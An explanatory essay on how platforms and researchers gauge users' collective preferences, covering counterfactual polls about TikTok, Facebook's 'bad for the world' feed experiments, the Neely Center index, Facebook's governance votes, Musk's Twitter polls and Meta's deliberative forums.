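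The other world is even vaguer when a poll asks about an era. In April 2026, an NBC News poll found that 47 percent of adults aged 18 to 29 would live in the past if they could, with the 1980s, 1990s and early 2000s especially popular. The Independent's *Gen Z wants to turn back the clock* (2026) reported this as a wish to live without smartphones and social media. Some respondents surely meant that, but others may have been thinking of cheaper rent or better music, and the answers don't show how many wanted to give up their phones.

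Results also depend on whom the pollsters count. Hypebot's *Gen Z is Still on TikTok, But They No Longer Trust It* reports that in a Harris Poll of March 2026, 25 percent wished TikTok had never been invented, little more than half the share in 2024. In the same poll, 60 percent of Gen Z users said they trusted TikTok less than they had a year earlier, so a sudden shift in its favor seems unlikely. If the 2026 figure covers only users, while the 2024 figure covered all young adults, that could explain much of the drop. Among the college students, 57 percent of all respondents preferred a world without TikTok, but only 33 percent of users did. Tubefilter (2026) describes the 25 percent only as a share of the poll's respondents, which leaves unclear whether non-users were counted, so the drop is weak evidence of a trend.

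There is less evidence about how people answer when they doubt the change could happen. Nobody who answers a "never invented" poll thinks their answer will make TikTok disappear, so agreeing has no consequences and may be a way to complain. In the student experiment, participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of recruiting enough students at 45 percent on average. Those who thought this more likely were no less negative about the platform. This suggests that disbelief did not produce the negative answers, but the researchers did not vary the odds, and optimistic students may have differed in other ways.

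### Writing a better question

A good counterfactual-world question specifies the product, who would lose it, for how long, and what would stay the same. For a university, it might read: "Suppose nobody at your university, including you, could use TikTok for the next school year. All other apps would work as they do now. Would you prefer this, or would you prefer TikTok to stay available to everyone?" Without the sentence about other apps, some people would imagine classmates moving to Instagram, while others would imagine them putting their phones away.

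The same survey should ask what respondents would want if they alone had to give up TikTok. Without that question, researchers can't tell whether someone who prefers a world without the app is in Ruth's position or dislikes the app and could happily leave today. The survey should also offer "no preference" and ask how strongly people feel, since the median student in the experiment was close to indifferent.

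Pollsters should also ask respondents the same questions about an ordinary product, such as a maps app. The score for that product shows how much of the result comes from a general dislike of technology or a habit of agreeing with survey statements. Pollsters should report users and non-users separately, and keep the wording and the group the same from year to year. If the change described in the question could happen, they should say what would trigger it. If it couldn't, they should not imply that it could.

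Surveys can also ask people about changing a product or limiting its use. In a separate survey of 500 Americans, Bursztyn and colleagues found that only 8 percent of iPhone owners would prefer a world without iPhones, but 91 percent would prefer Apple to release a new one every other year instead of every year. Likewise, half of the young people in the BSI survey said that a social media curfew would improve their lives, almost twice the share who would rather social media did not exist. People can picture a curfew, or notifications being turned off for everyone at night, more easily than a world without the platform, and a platform could try either change.

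## Asking whether a post is good or bad for the world

Asking whether a single post is good or bad for the world produces answers that a ranking formula can use to choose between posts. Knowing that a third of an app's users wish the app did not exist doesn't help with ranking, because it gives no reason to show a recipe ahead of a street fight. A survey prediction model can extend the answers about single posts to posts that nobody has rated, and the platform can then move those posts up or down.

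The question also lets people judge an app's posts separately. Someone may value its first-aid videos and wish it would stop spreading quarrels between strangers. One survey question would record Ruth's view that the site should not promote the supermarket video. She could answer without imagining a different world, because the video is in front of her.

Several participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had often seen significant differences between platform users' answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?"

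### P(Bad for the World)

Facebook ran the best-known tests of the idea, named "P(Bad for the World)." Staff shared the findings on the company's internal network in November 2020, and *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reported on the tests in The New York Times that month. The entrepreneur Roddy Lindsay explained in an opinion piece for The Information that the name refers to the probability (P), from 0 to 100 percent, that a user would rate a given post as bad for the world.

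The company began by asking users whether certain posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. Users were more likely to call a post bad if many people had seen it, which some employees said alarmed them. According to another internal document from 2020, which Cunningham and colleagues quote, this was especially true of the top 1 or 2 percent of posts by reach. Users called those posts good for the world less often than average and bad more often.

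Popular posts may have been rated worse because Facebook's algorithm gave the widest distribution to the worst posts. Some of the pattern could also come from popular posts reaching people who were never going to like them. Suppose a post mocks one political party, and 60 percent of that party's supporters would call it bad for the world, compared with 5 percent of its opponents. If its audience has nine opponents for every supporter, 10.5 percent of viewers would call it bad. If it then spreads until the audience is evenly split, the share rises to 32.5 percent, although nobody has changed their mind. Facebook would have needed to show popular and obscure posts to the same random group of users to separate the two explanations.

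The team next trained a model to predict which posts users would consider bad for the world, and demoted those posts in the feed. In early tests this made objectionable content less visible, but people also opened Facebook less often. Company executives closely watch the number of these visits, which they call sessions. According to the team's summary, the results were good except for the decrease in sessions, "which motivated us to try a different approach."

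In the second version, the team demoted more posts, but demoted each one less strongly. A larger number of objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds than under the first version, and neither sessions nor time spent fell. Facebook approved this version.

A hypothetical example shows why a gentler penalty might reduce engagement so little. Suppose a post that users would call bad for the world scores 10, and the next three posts score 9.5, 8 and 6. Halving its score to 5 puts it below all three. A 10 percent cut lowers it to 9, so it drops one place and the user probably still sees it. Across many posts, the small cut mostly reorders those with similar scores, and the most engaging material stays near the top.

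Facebook has not published the real penalties, and the account in The Times doesn't report how far views of objectionable posts fell in either version, how many sessions were lost in the first version, how many people were in the tests or how long the tests lasted. It is also unclear whether the model lowered a post's ranking for everyone or only for the viewers most likely to object to it. The latter would have left the post in front of everyone else, as with TikTok's question about whether a video suits the platform.

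A Facebook spokesman, Joe Osborne, replied that the company never changes the News Feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that the people who had spoken to The Times had no authority over such decisions. Usage could still be one consideration among several under that statement, and the team wrote in its summary that it tried something else because sessions fell. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of cleaning up the platform, more firmly denied that Facebook had shelved two other projects because they reduced usage. One would have told people when they had interacted with false news, and the other demoted posts that provoke many hateful comments.

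A former member of Facebook's integrity staff told Newton, in *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, that most of the documents leaked the following year were posts and comment threads, which anyone at the company could write and which often lacked context. This calls for more caution about the one-sentence finding on the top 1 or 2 percent than about the demotion experiments, because the company later approved a version of the model.

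Without the numbers missing from the published account, we can't tell whether the drop in sessions would have lasted. It may have been temporary, since early changes in usage can reverse, as they did in Facebook's test of removing quality terms. Lindsay argued that Facebook should accept a short-term loss and train its algorithms on surveys like this one. But some people may have opened the app less because the posts they came for were harder to find, in which case their usage would not have recovered with time.

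### Why Facebook chose this question

According to a 2020 Facebook document, the question was "meant to support demotion models that would reduce unwanted negative experiences." Cunningham and colleagues also relay former employees' claim that Facebook chose the wording because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation.

If that is right, the correlation suggests that ordinary users, asked a vague question, tend to object to the same posts that fact-checkers and classifiers flag, which is encouraging. But it also means that the company already knew what it wanted to demote and looked for a question whose answers would support that. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try wordings until it finds "an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial intervention."

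Facebook had reason to want its users' support for its ranking decisions. In the days after the 2020 election, as false claims about discarded ballots spread, Mark Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to a secret score for the quality of news publishers. The change, which the company said was temporary, made CNN and NPR more visible and Breitbart and Occupy Democrats less visible. A company that demotes publishers using its own secret score has to defend that score, but it can justify demoting posts that users call bad for the world by citing their answers. This defense depends on how the company chose the question, so a company that tried ten wordings should publish the results of all ten.

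### Whether Facebook cares

Facebook had been asking users about the company itself for years before it asked them whether posts were good or bad for the world. By early 2016 it was tracking "Cares About Us" (CAU), a measure of how much people thought Facebook cared about them. Zuckerberg had made raising this score a priority for two years and considered it when judging product and revenue decisions, according to Business Insider's *Facebook obsessively tracks whether you think it 'cares' about you* (2016), which drew on reporting by The Information. The company also measured whether users saw it as innovative and as a force for good.

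CAU is only loosely a collective question, because people can believe that Facebook cares about its users and still think it harms the world. "Force for good" is closer to one, and Facebook later asked users a version of it. Quartz reported that a survey asking whether Facebook was good for the world had appeared in the middle of two employees' home screens, like a pop-up ad. The Associated Press' *Facebook asks users if they think it's 'good for the world'* (2018) described the company running the poll again in April 2018, during a privacy scandal. The poll appeared under the heading "We'd like to do better," with answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree." Neither report includes the results.

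The events that moved CAU show why answers about the company as a whole are a poor guide to ranking posts. CAU rose when Facebook let people in Paris mark themselves safe after the 2015 attacks, while the Ice Bucket Challenge was spreading, and in months when the feed carried fewer ads. It fell when LGBTQ users criticized the rule requiring real names, and during an argument in India over Facebook's limited free internet service. Engineers could reduce the number of ads again, but they couldn't reproduce a charity craze by changing the feed. Some employees also wondered whether the company went too far to raise CAU, for example with the "Have a good day!" banners at the top of people's feeds, which could make Facebook seem kinder without changing the posts below them.

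Cunningham and colleagues found that even substantial product changes, tested on large samples, generally had no statistically significant effect on whether users thought Facebook cared about them. One internal document described such measures as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions." In an internal survey that Roose and colleagues reviewed, about half of Facebook's own staff said in November 2020 that the company was having a positive impact on the world, down from roughly three-quarters earlier that year.

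### Measuring from outside

Researchers without access to a platform can survey people about their past month on it, but not about a post they have just seen there. The Neely Center at the University of Southern California does this for 16 services, including email and text messaging. Its Social Media Index resembles a survey that Meta ran internally to track how many users had recently seen bullying, nudity or misinformation. The Neely Center asks the same questions of members of the Understanding America Study, a nationally representative panel surveyed repeatedly, so it can also compare companies.

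The key question is whether users of each service have, in the past 28 days, "witnessed or experienced content that [they] would consider bad for the world" there. The examples given are misleading, hateful or unnecessarily divisive content. Another question covers whether anything on the service affected the respondent negatively, and two more cover learning something useful and connecting meaningfully with others.

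The first wave, in spring 2023, had a sample of 1,965. The Neely Center's *Social Media Index* (2023) lists the services with the highest and lowest rates:

| Experience in the past 28 days | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Saw content they considered bad for the world | Twitter 31.3%, Facebook 27.7% | Facetime 1.8%, LinkedIn 2% |
| Experienced something that affected them negatively | Nextdoor 26.1%, Twitter 21.2% | LinkedIn 1.6%, Facetime 2% |

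People evidently distinguish between being affected personally by content and seeing content that is bad for the world. Nextdoor, an app for neighbors, had the most users who reported being affected themselves, but was not among the top two for content that was bad for the world. On Twitter, about 10 percentage points more people had seen something bad for the world than had been affected personally.

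The latest available wave ran from October 2024 to early January 2025, around a presidential election. X (formerly Twitter) still had the highest rate, at 33 percent, followed by Facebook at 25 percent. Discord and Pinterest had the lowest. Motyl's *Social Media Experiences Across Nearly 2 Years* found no statistically significant change since 2023 on any of the 16 services. The largest changes were a rise of 3.5 points on Nextdoor and a fall of 3.1 on TikTok. Designing Tomorrow's *USC Marshall Neely Ethics & Technology Indices* summarizes a survey in Poland that also found the highest rates of negative experiences on X and Facebook.

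These differences between services are too large and too steady to be noise, but they don't isolate the effect of an algorithm. The index counts a person who saw one bad post the same as a person who saw a hundred, so someone who scrolls through hundreds of posts by strangers has more chances to be counted than someone who makes two video calls. Subject matter also affects the score. An app full of politics will score worse than one full of home decorating ideas, even if both rank posts in the same way. The users answering the survey also change over time. X lost more than a quarter of its monthly American adult users over the two years, and if those who disliked its content most were the most likely to leave, the rate could have stayed flat while the feed got worse.

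### The post or the news in it

A reader who calls a truthful report of a massacre bad for the world may mean that the killing was bad, that the report will frighten people, or that the site should not have shown it. Only the last is a reason to demote the post.

The Neely Center asked people who had seen such content what it was about and what they feared it would do. They mainly chose politics, local news, health and crime as the subjects. They expected it to mislead people, increase hate, fear or anger between groups, deepen political polarization, or raise the risk of violence. The shares are unreliable because Motyl's *What on social media is bad for the world?* (2024) gives the same four percentages for the subjects as for the effects. Still, most of the feared effects are effects on a post's audience, so many respondents seem to have understood the question as its designers intended,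 perhaps helped by its examples.

But these subjects also dominate the news, and answers to these surveys follow events. When the center asked people to describe their negative experiences in their own words, the most common new topic in early 2024 was the Israeli invasion of Gaza. A year earlier, some had mentioned a controversy in a women's college basketball game. Motyl's *How negative experiences on social media changed in the last 12 months* (2024) treats this as a sign that the answers are valid, and the references to current events do show that people were describing things they had really seen. But the numbers could also rise because a war began, even if no platform changed how its feed works.

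An experiment with altered feeds points to the same difficulty. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested several alternative ranking algorithms and combined users' answers to the four Neely questions about the previous two weeks into a single index. Across all the algorithms, the index fell by 0.038 standard deviations, a very small decline in people's experience. Two algorithms were mainly responsible: one that added news to the feed, which lowered the index by 0.068, and one that added posts challenging stereotypes, which lowered it by 0.064. An algorithm that demoted toxic posts and promoted ones that bridge political divides produced no significant decline.

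The researchers don't know why the two algorithms had this effect. They suggest that bad news causes bad feelings, that people find it unpleasant to have their assumptions contradicted, and that the new posts may have replaced ones from accounts people had chosen to follow. Three of the four questions are personal, so the index could fall even if people didn't see more content they considered bad for the world. But if the first explanation is right, a platform that trained its feed on answers like these could hide accurate reports of grim events.

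Facebook's wording added another ambiguity. In 2020 it asked, "Is this kind of post good for the world?" Someone who dislikes political posts in general could answer no for a careful, accurate one.

Asking "Would it be better or worse if more people saw this post?" would avoid most of this confusion, because a reader could say that a massacre is terrible and that everyone should know about it. Rathje and colleagues came close to this approach in *People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content*, where they asked 511 Americans what does and what should go viral. Respondents said that divisive posts, moral outrage, negative content and misinformation are likely to spread widely but should not. They thought that accurate, nuanced and educational content should go viral but usually doesn't.

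### Whether partisans agree

These views varied little with respondents' politics, demographics or amount of social media use. This is the best evidence that a collective question about posts could get broad support, since it suggests that people on the left and right want roughly the same kinds of content to spread.

However, the survey asked about kinds of content, and a platform has to rank individual posts. Nearly everyone is against misinformation, but the people who shared stories about discarded ballots in November 2020 presumably didn't think they were spreading any. A Republican and a Democrat could agree that divisive posts should not go viral but disagree about which posts are divisive. Sharing behavior gives some reason to expect this disagreement. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) found that posts about political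 opponents were substantially more likely to be shared. Some people who share these posts may know they are divisive, while others may think their opponents deserve such posts.

In the Neely wave that ended in February 2024, about a third of X users had seen something there that they considered bad for the world. About a quarter had seen political content that they considered bad for the world, so most of the people who objected to something on X objected at least partly to political content.

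Some evidence suggests that people agree about particular posts, though most of it comes from engagement or from questions about quality. An internal Facebook study from 2020, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that comments that engaged a politically diverse audience tended to be much better than those that engaged a uniform one, with more helpful and respectful language. Another, from 2022, found that the company could identify low-quality sources by finding accounts whose posts drew negative reactions from diverse users. When Facebook asked people in 2019 whether a comment was of high or low quality, their answers correlated with its measures of bullying and incivility, and models built on those answers reportedly worked well in languages other than English. People with different politics apparently agree that some posts are bad, though they probably agree more easily about abuse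 than about a disputed election claim.

None of these studies asked supporters of different parties whether the same post was good or bad for the world. Surveys inside an app won't produce this comparison by chance, because they ask people about posts from their own feeds, and partisans see different posts. Milli and colleagues similarly had 806 Twitter users rate tweets from their own timelines. A direct test would show the same posts to a politically balanced sample and ask each person whether the post is accurate, whether the event it describes is bad, and whether more people should see it. If answers to the last question split by party even for posts that both sides accepted as accurate, respondents would be judging posts by which side they favor.

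Until someone runs that test, an average "bad for the world" score could hide a lot of disagreement. In the example of the post that mocks one party, 60 percent of that party's supporters and 5 percent of its opponents would call it bad for the world. With equal numbers of each, the post scores 32.5 percent. A fake giveaway that 30 percent of both groups call bad scores 30 percent, so a formula based on the average would demote the political post more. If the mocked party's supporters made up only 30 percent of respondents, the political post would score 21.5 percent, while a mirror-image post mocking the larger party would score 43.5 percent. The platform would then protect the larger party from ridicule about twice as strongly.

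A platform could use the lower of the two groups' rates instead. The giveaway would then score 30 percent and the political post 5 percent, and neither party could get a post demoted on its own. But a false story about discarded ballots would also score low if the people who like it believe it. Stories of that kind were among the most popular on Facebook in the month its engineers posted their results.

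## Letting every user vote

When a company surveys its users, it chooses the question, decides how to combine the answers, and can ignore the result. An open vote can limit that freedom because the company announces in advance what users will vote on, every user may take part, and anyone can see the count. If the company has also promised to follow the result, users can overrule the company.

In *What would it take to turn Facebook into a democracy?*, Engelmann and Herzog borrow an argument for workplace democracy, which holds that people with power over others should be accountable to them, especially when important interests are at stake. A vote can also help with a collective trap. Ruth can't change the app for her friends through her own settings, but a binding vote could turn autoplay off for everyone at once. Nobody would need a model to predict her answer. The two strangers in the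 supermarket video might still have no say, because platforms that hold votes give them to account holders.

### Facebook's site-governance votes

In early 2009, Facebook changed its terms so that it could keep using people's information for advertising after they left the site. Users and privacy groups protested, and the company backed down. That February, Facebook (2009) also promised users a vote on its governing documents, which set out what users may do and what the company may do with their data. Simon Davies, the director of Privacy International, called the step unprecedented but warned that "the devil will be in the detail."

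Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos reconstruct Facebook's voting procedure in *A Democracy called Facebook?* Facebook would publish a draft, invite comments, and hold a vote if 7,000 users commented. The result was binding if more than 30 percent of users who had logged on in the previous 30 days took part. Otherwise the vote was advisory, and Facebook made the decision. The company kept control of its products, so users presumably could not have voted on the feed's ranking formula.

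| Vote | Choice | Votes cast | Turnout | Result | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | New governing documents or the old terms | More than 600,000 | 0.3% | 74.4% for the new documents | Adopted the new documents |
| June 2012 | Revised documents or the existing ones | 342,632 | 0.04% | 86.9% for the existing documents | Adopted the revisions |
| December 2012 | Further revisions, including an end to voting, or the existing documents | 668,872 | 0.06% | 88.1% for the existing documents | Adopted the revisions |

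Facebook did what it had proposed after all three votes. In 2009 the voters agreed with it, and it adopted the documents even though the vote wasn't binding, according to ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents* (2009). In June 2012 the voters disagreed, but Facebook adopted the revisions anyway. In its statement, reproduced in the Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*, the company said only that it had "considered a number of factors." *Our Site Governance Vote* (Schrage, 2012), a post by the Facebook vice president responsible for public policy, reports the December result. An outside auditor confirmed both 2012 counts, so the dispute was not about whether Facebook had counted honestly.

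eWeek's *Facebook to End User Voting on Privacy Policies* points out that as the site grew, 7,000 comments became easier to collect and 30 percent turnout became harder to reach. A binding vote needed about 60 million people in 2009 and 318 million by December 2012, more than the population of the United States. After the first vote, Facebook's general counsel said the company would consider lowering the 30 percent threshold, but it never did.

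Schrage gave several reasons for ending the votes. In June, he wrote in *The Facebook Site Governance Vote* (Schrage, 2012) that Facebook had become a public company and now answered to regulators, including the Federal Trade Commission and the Irish data protection authority. In November, he added in *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents* (Schrage, 2012) that the 7,000-comment trigger had encouraged "the quantity of comments over their quality."

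The second complaint was accurate. Engelmann and colleagues analyzed 5,269 comments from around the final vote and found many copied texts, some of which falsely claimed to change who owned the data on a user's profile. But Facebook decided whether to hold a vote by counting comments, so posting the same sentence thousands of times was a sensible way to get one. Even so, only two of the eleven proposals that needed 7,000 comments got them. The argument about regulators is weaker, because a regulator can make Facebook obey the law but doesn't ask users which of two lawful policies they prefer.

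### What low turnout means

A turnout threshold stops a small, organized group from deciding for everyone. Only 589,141 people, about one in 1,600 users, voted in December 2012, and it is hard to see why they should decide for a billion users. But when a vote missed the threshold, the decision went back to Facebook, so everyone who didn't vote, for whatever reason, helped leave the choice with the company. Facebook adopted its own draft, which fewer than 80,000 people had voted for.

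Defenders of user votes also blame the way Facebook ran them. In 2009, Facebook asked people to compare two sets of lengthy policy documents. The Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009) concluded that this was enough to explain the turnout. In 2012, users who wanted to keep the right to vote had to know to choose "Existing Documents." Facebook announced the proposal to end voting on November 21, the day before Thanksgiving, and closed the comments a week later.

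Facebook emailed more than a billion users about the final vote, according to Talking Points Memo's *Facebook Emailed More Than 1B Users About Governance Vote*, and Schrage says the company also announced it in their news feeds. Some commenters complained that they had found the message in a spam folder or a day after voting closed, but these complaints don't establish how many people missed the notice. Engelmann and colleagues add that Facebook knew how to do better, because its messages had measurably raised turnout in an experiment on 61 million users during the 2010 congressional elections.

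Better publicity would probably not have raised turnout enough. Rainey Reitman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said in Transcend's *Facebook’s Privacy Vote* that it was "simply impossible" to get 30 percent of users to vote on anything. She still thought the vote was worthwhile because it showed Facebook that people feared losing their say.

Twitter later provided a rough test of Reitman's claim, with questions that anyone could read in five seconds and answer with one tap.

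### Elon Musk's polls

Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and soon began putting decisions to its users through the site's ordinary poll feature.

| Poll | Question | Votes | Result | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Should Twitter reinstate Donald Trump? | 15,085,458 | 51.8% yes | Musk restored the account |
| November 2022 | Should suspended accounts get a "general amnesty," except for lawbreaking or egregious spam? | More than 3.16 million | 72.4% yes | Musk announced an amnesty |
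| December 2022 | Should accounts suspended for allegedly sharing Musk's location return now or in seven days? | About 3.7 million | 58.7% now | Musk restored most of them |
| December 2022 | "Should I step down as head of Twitter?" | 17,502,391 | 57.5% yes | Musk stayed for the time being and proposed letting only subscribers vote |

The first two counts come from ABC News (Australia)'s *Elon Musk reinstates Donald Trump's Twitter account* and The Express Tribune's *Elon Musk says Twitter to provide 'amnesty' to some suspended accounts* (2022), and the last from *Twitter votes for Musk to step down as CEO* (Gordon, 2022). That last poll was open for 12 hours on a much smaller site than Facebook, yet it drew 26 times as many votes as Facebook's largest. So a clear question about something people care about can greatly raise turnout. But Twitter had about 238 million daily users that year,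 so turnout was about 7 percent even if every vote came from a different person. Under Facebook's rule, the result would have been advisory.

The polls replaced a slower process that Musk had promised. He had said he would restore no accounts until a content moderation council met, and Techdirt's *It's Not The Decision, But The Process* (2022) criticized the Trump poll for bypassing the council. Musk accused activist groups of breaking a deal over the council, according to *Elon Musk promises to reinstate suspended accounts* (Banares, 2022).

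Musk also polled users twice on when to restore the suspended accounts, several of which belonged to journalists. The first poll offered four choices: now, tomorrow, in seven days, or longer. "Now" got the most votes, and Musk said there had been "too many options," according to ThePrint. His objection was reasonable, since "now" could have won even if most voters wanted some delay, but he raised it after seeing the result. "Now" won again in the second poll, which had two options, and he accepted the result. Fortune (2022) reported that most of the accounts were back the next morning.

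The poll on Musk's own job had a different outcome. Shortly before it, he had apologized for a new rule against linking to rival networks and promised a vote on all major policy changes. He also said he would abide by the poll's result. The day after it opened, a user suggested that only paying subscribers should vote on policy, and Musk replied, "Good point. Twitter will make that change." *Musk suggests major change to Twitter polls* (Gordon, 2022) notes that subscriptions were then on sale in only five countries. Japan, Twitter's second-largest market, was not one of them. Musk was still chief executive in March 2023, when he announced that only verified accounts could vote in polls from April 15. DW's *Twitter changes to benefit 'blue check' accounts only* (2023) reports that he gave bots as the reason.

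Bots were a problem, and Musk said during the Trump poll that they were affecting the numbers. *The people have spoken—or maybe not* (Alba, 2022) reports that the nonprofit Accountable Tech then bought as many as 26,261 votes on its own poll for $57. For another $13, the nonprofit added 2,000 votes to each side of a stranger's poll, and Twitter counted them all. However, the sellers couldn't supply half a million votes within 24 hours. The margin was about 543,000 votes in the Trump poll and about 2.6 million in the poll on Musk's job. One customer of these services could not have reversed either result, though a better-equipped group might have reversed the Trump poll.

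Outsiders can't check the votes in Twitter's polls, and perhaps the company can't either. Yoel Roth, its former head of trust and safety, said that when Twitter launched polls in 2015, it chose privacy over keeping logs, so it wouldn't know who had voted for what. Two other former employees told Alba that Twitter seemed to have no way to remove fake votes once a poll had closed.

Musk kept using polls after restricting them. In December 2023, he asked users whether to reinstate Alex Jones, who had repeatedly called the Sandy Hook school shooting a hoax. The poll drew nearly 2 million votes, about 70 percent of them in favor. Musk had previously refused to let Jones back, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk restores X account of conspiracy theorist Alex Jones* (2023). He was not obliged to hold the poll, but he restored the account within hours of the result.

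### Who writes the ballot

The choice of question matters more in a vote than in a survey because a vote can decide the issue. Musk chose which accounts to ask about, what the options were, and when to ask again. Facebook's users could comment on a draft but couldn't propose their own. Before the final vote and on its first day, German and English speakers posted the same request to vote on the demands of Our Policy, a campaign site that the privacy activist Max Schrems created. Engelmann and colleagues found that Facebook did not respond.

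Users also had to accept or reject each set of documents whole. The December 2012 package contained new filters for messages, the combining of Instagram data with Facebook profiles, and the end of voting. Someone who liked the filters and wanted to keep the vote couldn't say so. Bundling can even produce a result that most voters oppose in every part. Suppose five users vote on three changes that matter equally to them, and each supports the package if they like at least two:

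| User | Change A | Change B | Change C | Package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | For | For | Against | For |
| 2 | For | Against | For | For |
| 3 | Against | For | For | For |
| 4 | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| 5 | Against | Against | Against | Against |

Five users vote on a package of changes. The package passes by three votes to two, although three of the five users oppose each change. If they had voted on each change separately, they would have rejected all of them.

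Separate lines don't help when the choice is a matter of degree. Ruth might want autoplay off after midnight, or off for children, and a yes-or-no vote on autoplay would make her pick whichever extreme she minds less. The vote would also count her the same as someone who barely cares. A survey can measure how strongly people feel, as the student experiment did with money. Supporters of voting may answer that everyone should count equally. That is a good reply when a platform is deciding who has authority over a rule, but a weaker one when it is trying to learn what the rule should be.

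Most of the other faults have possible remedies. Engelmann and colleagues would let users help draft policies, give them more time, drop unrealistic turnout requirements, and have outside groups offer competing explanations of the options. Engelmann and Herzog suggest separate chambers for users, employees and investors, with protection for minorities such as speakers of smaller languages. They also want to verify that each voter is a unique person, without shutting out people who lack identity documents.

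A user vote does not bind a company that can still change the rules by itself. Facebook's promise of a vote was in documents it could rewrite whenever turnout fell short, and it did so to remove the promise. Users who expect this have little reason to vote. Coghill (2026) makes a similar point in *What Happens When You Have a Choice?*, which presents the People's Assembly, a project for self-government at the community-run network Blacksky. Many people, Coghill writes, doubt that anyone will take their input seriously, partly because of how large technology companies have behaved.

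Schneider (2024) proposes giving users a lasting role in the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. Users could elect some of its members. Alternatively, the board could choose users at random and pay them to take part, so millions of people would not have to read the documents.

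## Deliberative polls and community forums

Panels spare most users the reading, but supporters also make a more basic argument, that a panel can show what the public might want if it had time to think. Most people have never considered how a platform should treat, for instance, a post that misleads readers without containing a false statement. They will answer if a pollster asks, but the answer may be a guess that they would drop after a few minutes' thought, and adding up many such guesses does not produce a considered judgment. Panel members, a few hundred people who resemble the public, read about the issue and argue over it before they answer.

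In October 2023, researchers asked 393 Americans how often an AI chatbot should tell people that they are talking to a machine. The most popular answer, chosen by 34 percent, was every time it replies. After a weekend of discussion, only 19 percent chose that answer, while 39 percent preferred a single notice at sign-up and 37 percent preferred occasional reminders (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*). A company acting on the first survey would have picked an option that four-fifths of the participants did not choose after discussion.

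Unlike Facebook's votes, a panel can include people who don't use the product. The 2023 sample came from the general public, and about 40 percent had never used a chatbot. Where users and non-users disagreed, non-users were generally more cautious, and the gaps tended to narrow after discussion. A panel on filming strangers could likewise include people without an account.

### How a deliberative poll works

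In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a recruited sample twice, before and after its members read balanced briefings, discuss in small groups and question experts. James Fishkin, who directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, developed the method in the late 1980s. Organizers have since used it in more than 50 countries and jurisdictions, and it played a role in constitutional changes in Mongolia, according to Democracy Technologies, whose reporter observed the 2023 event. That event was one of Meta's "community forums," the company's name for its panels, and it went through these steps:

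1. The polling company YouGov interviewed 16,344 adults in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. About a third, 5,476 people, said they were interested in joining online discussions.
2. The researchers invited 3,974 of them and assigned the other 1,502 to a control group. Both groups rated a list of proposals, mostly on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support).
3. Participants received a 50-page briefing on how chatbots work and what the forum would discuss. The materials set out arguments for and against the proposals, and an advisory committee had checked them.
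4. On each day of a weekend, participants met by video in groups of about 8 to 12. Software ran the discussion, gave each speaker up to 45 seconds and prompted people who had been quiet. Near the end, each group drafted questions for the experts.
5. Everyone then joined a larger session, where a panel of six experts answered the questions that the groups had voted for.
6. Participants rated the same proposals again. So did the control group, which had received no briefing and joined no discussion.

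The control group is there because opinions can change for other reasons, such as a story in the news. Answering a survey may also make people think about its subject. The researchers therefore subtract one change from the other:

Effect of the forum = participants' change − control group's change

One proposal would have let chatbots use people's past conversations without telling them. Among American participants, average support fell by 0.97 points, to 4.15 out of 10. Support in the control group also fell, by 0.37 points, so the forum itself accounts for a fall of about 0.6 points.

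If participants hear the best arguments against their opinion and keep it, Fishkin's team still treats that opinion as a considered judgment, so the method does not depend on people changing their minds.

### From climate posts to virtual worlds

Meta has run or joined at least six panels since 2022. It describes five in an overview last updated in March 2026, and Stanford reported on the sixth, about AI glasses, in June 2026.

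| Date | Subject | Participants | Countries | Change that Meta credits to the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Misleading climate posts | 257 | 5 | None named |
| December 2022 | Bullying in virtual worlds | More than 6,300 | 32 | A speech-detection tool, "mute assist" |
| October 2023 | AI chatbots | 1,545 | 4 | None named |
| October 2024 | AI agents | 887 | 5 | None named |
| November 2025 | AI agents, with five other companies | 503 | 2 | None named |
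| November 2025 | AI glasses | 319 | 1 | None named |

Meta ran the climate panels as a pilot with the Behavioural Insights Team, a firm that applies behavioral research to policy. The two organizations asked Facebook users in Brazil, France, India, Nigeria and the United States what Meta should do about climate posts that may mislead people but contain no false claim for fact-checkers to debunk. Meta's *Our Community Forum on Climate Misinformation* calls this a proof of concept, which is fair given that the sample had about 50 people per country. Afterwards, 80 percent of participants said users like them should have a say in policy, according to The Verge Today's *Facebook user written moderation rules experiment*.

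Meta (2022) wrote that the results had "helped inform our approach to climate content," but it did not say how, and no later change can be traced to the panels. The Heinrich Böll Foundation (2025) found that two of Meta's climate information tools had disappeared from its public documentation by 2025. Those tools provided information about climate science, so their disappearance is weak evidence about how Meta treats misleading posts, but it does not suggest that climate had become a priority.

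The next forum was far larger. It concerned the "metaverse," Meta's term for shared virtual worlds that people enter through headsets and other devices, and in particular the members-only spaces that users can create there. The company wanted to know how far the owner of a platform should go to prevent bullying in spaces that people have chosen to join and may regard as private. Participants in 32 countries, speaking 23 languages, considered 56 proposals. Support rose for all of the proposals below, but by much more for some than for others, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab*:

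| Proposal for members-only spaces | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Platform owners should have access to video capture | 59% | 71% |
| After repeated bullying, the space's creator should have to take a course in moderation | 67% | 78% |
| After repeated bullying, users should see a notice when they enter | 76% | 85% |
| After repeated bullying, the platform should remove the space | 39% | 43% |
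| After repeated bullying, the platform should ban the creator from making more such spaces | 38% | 45% |

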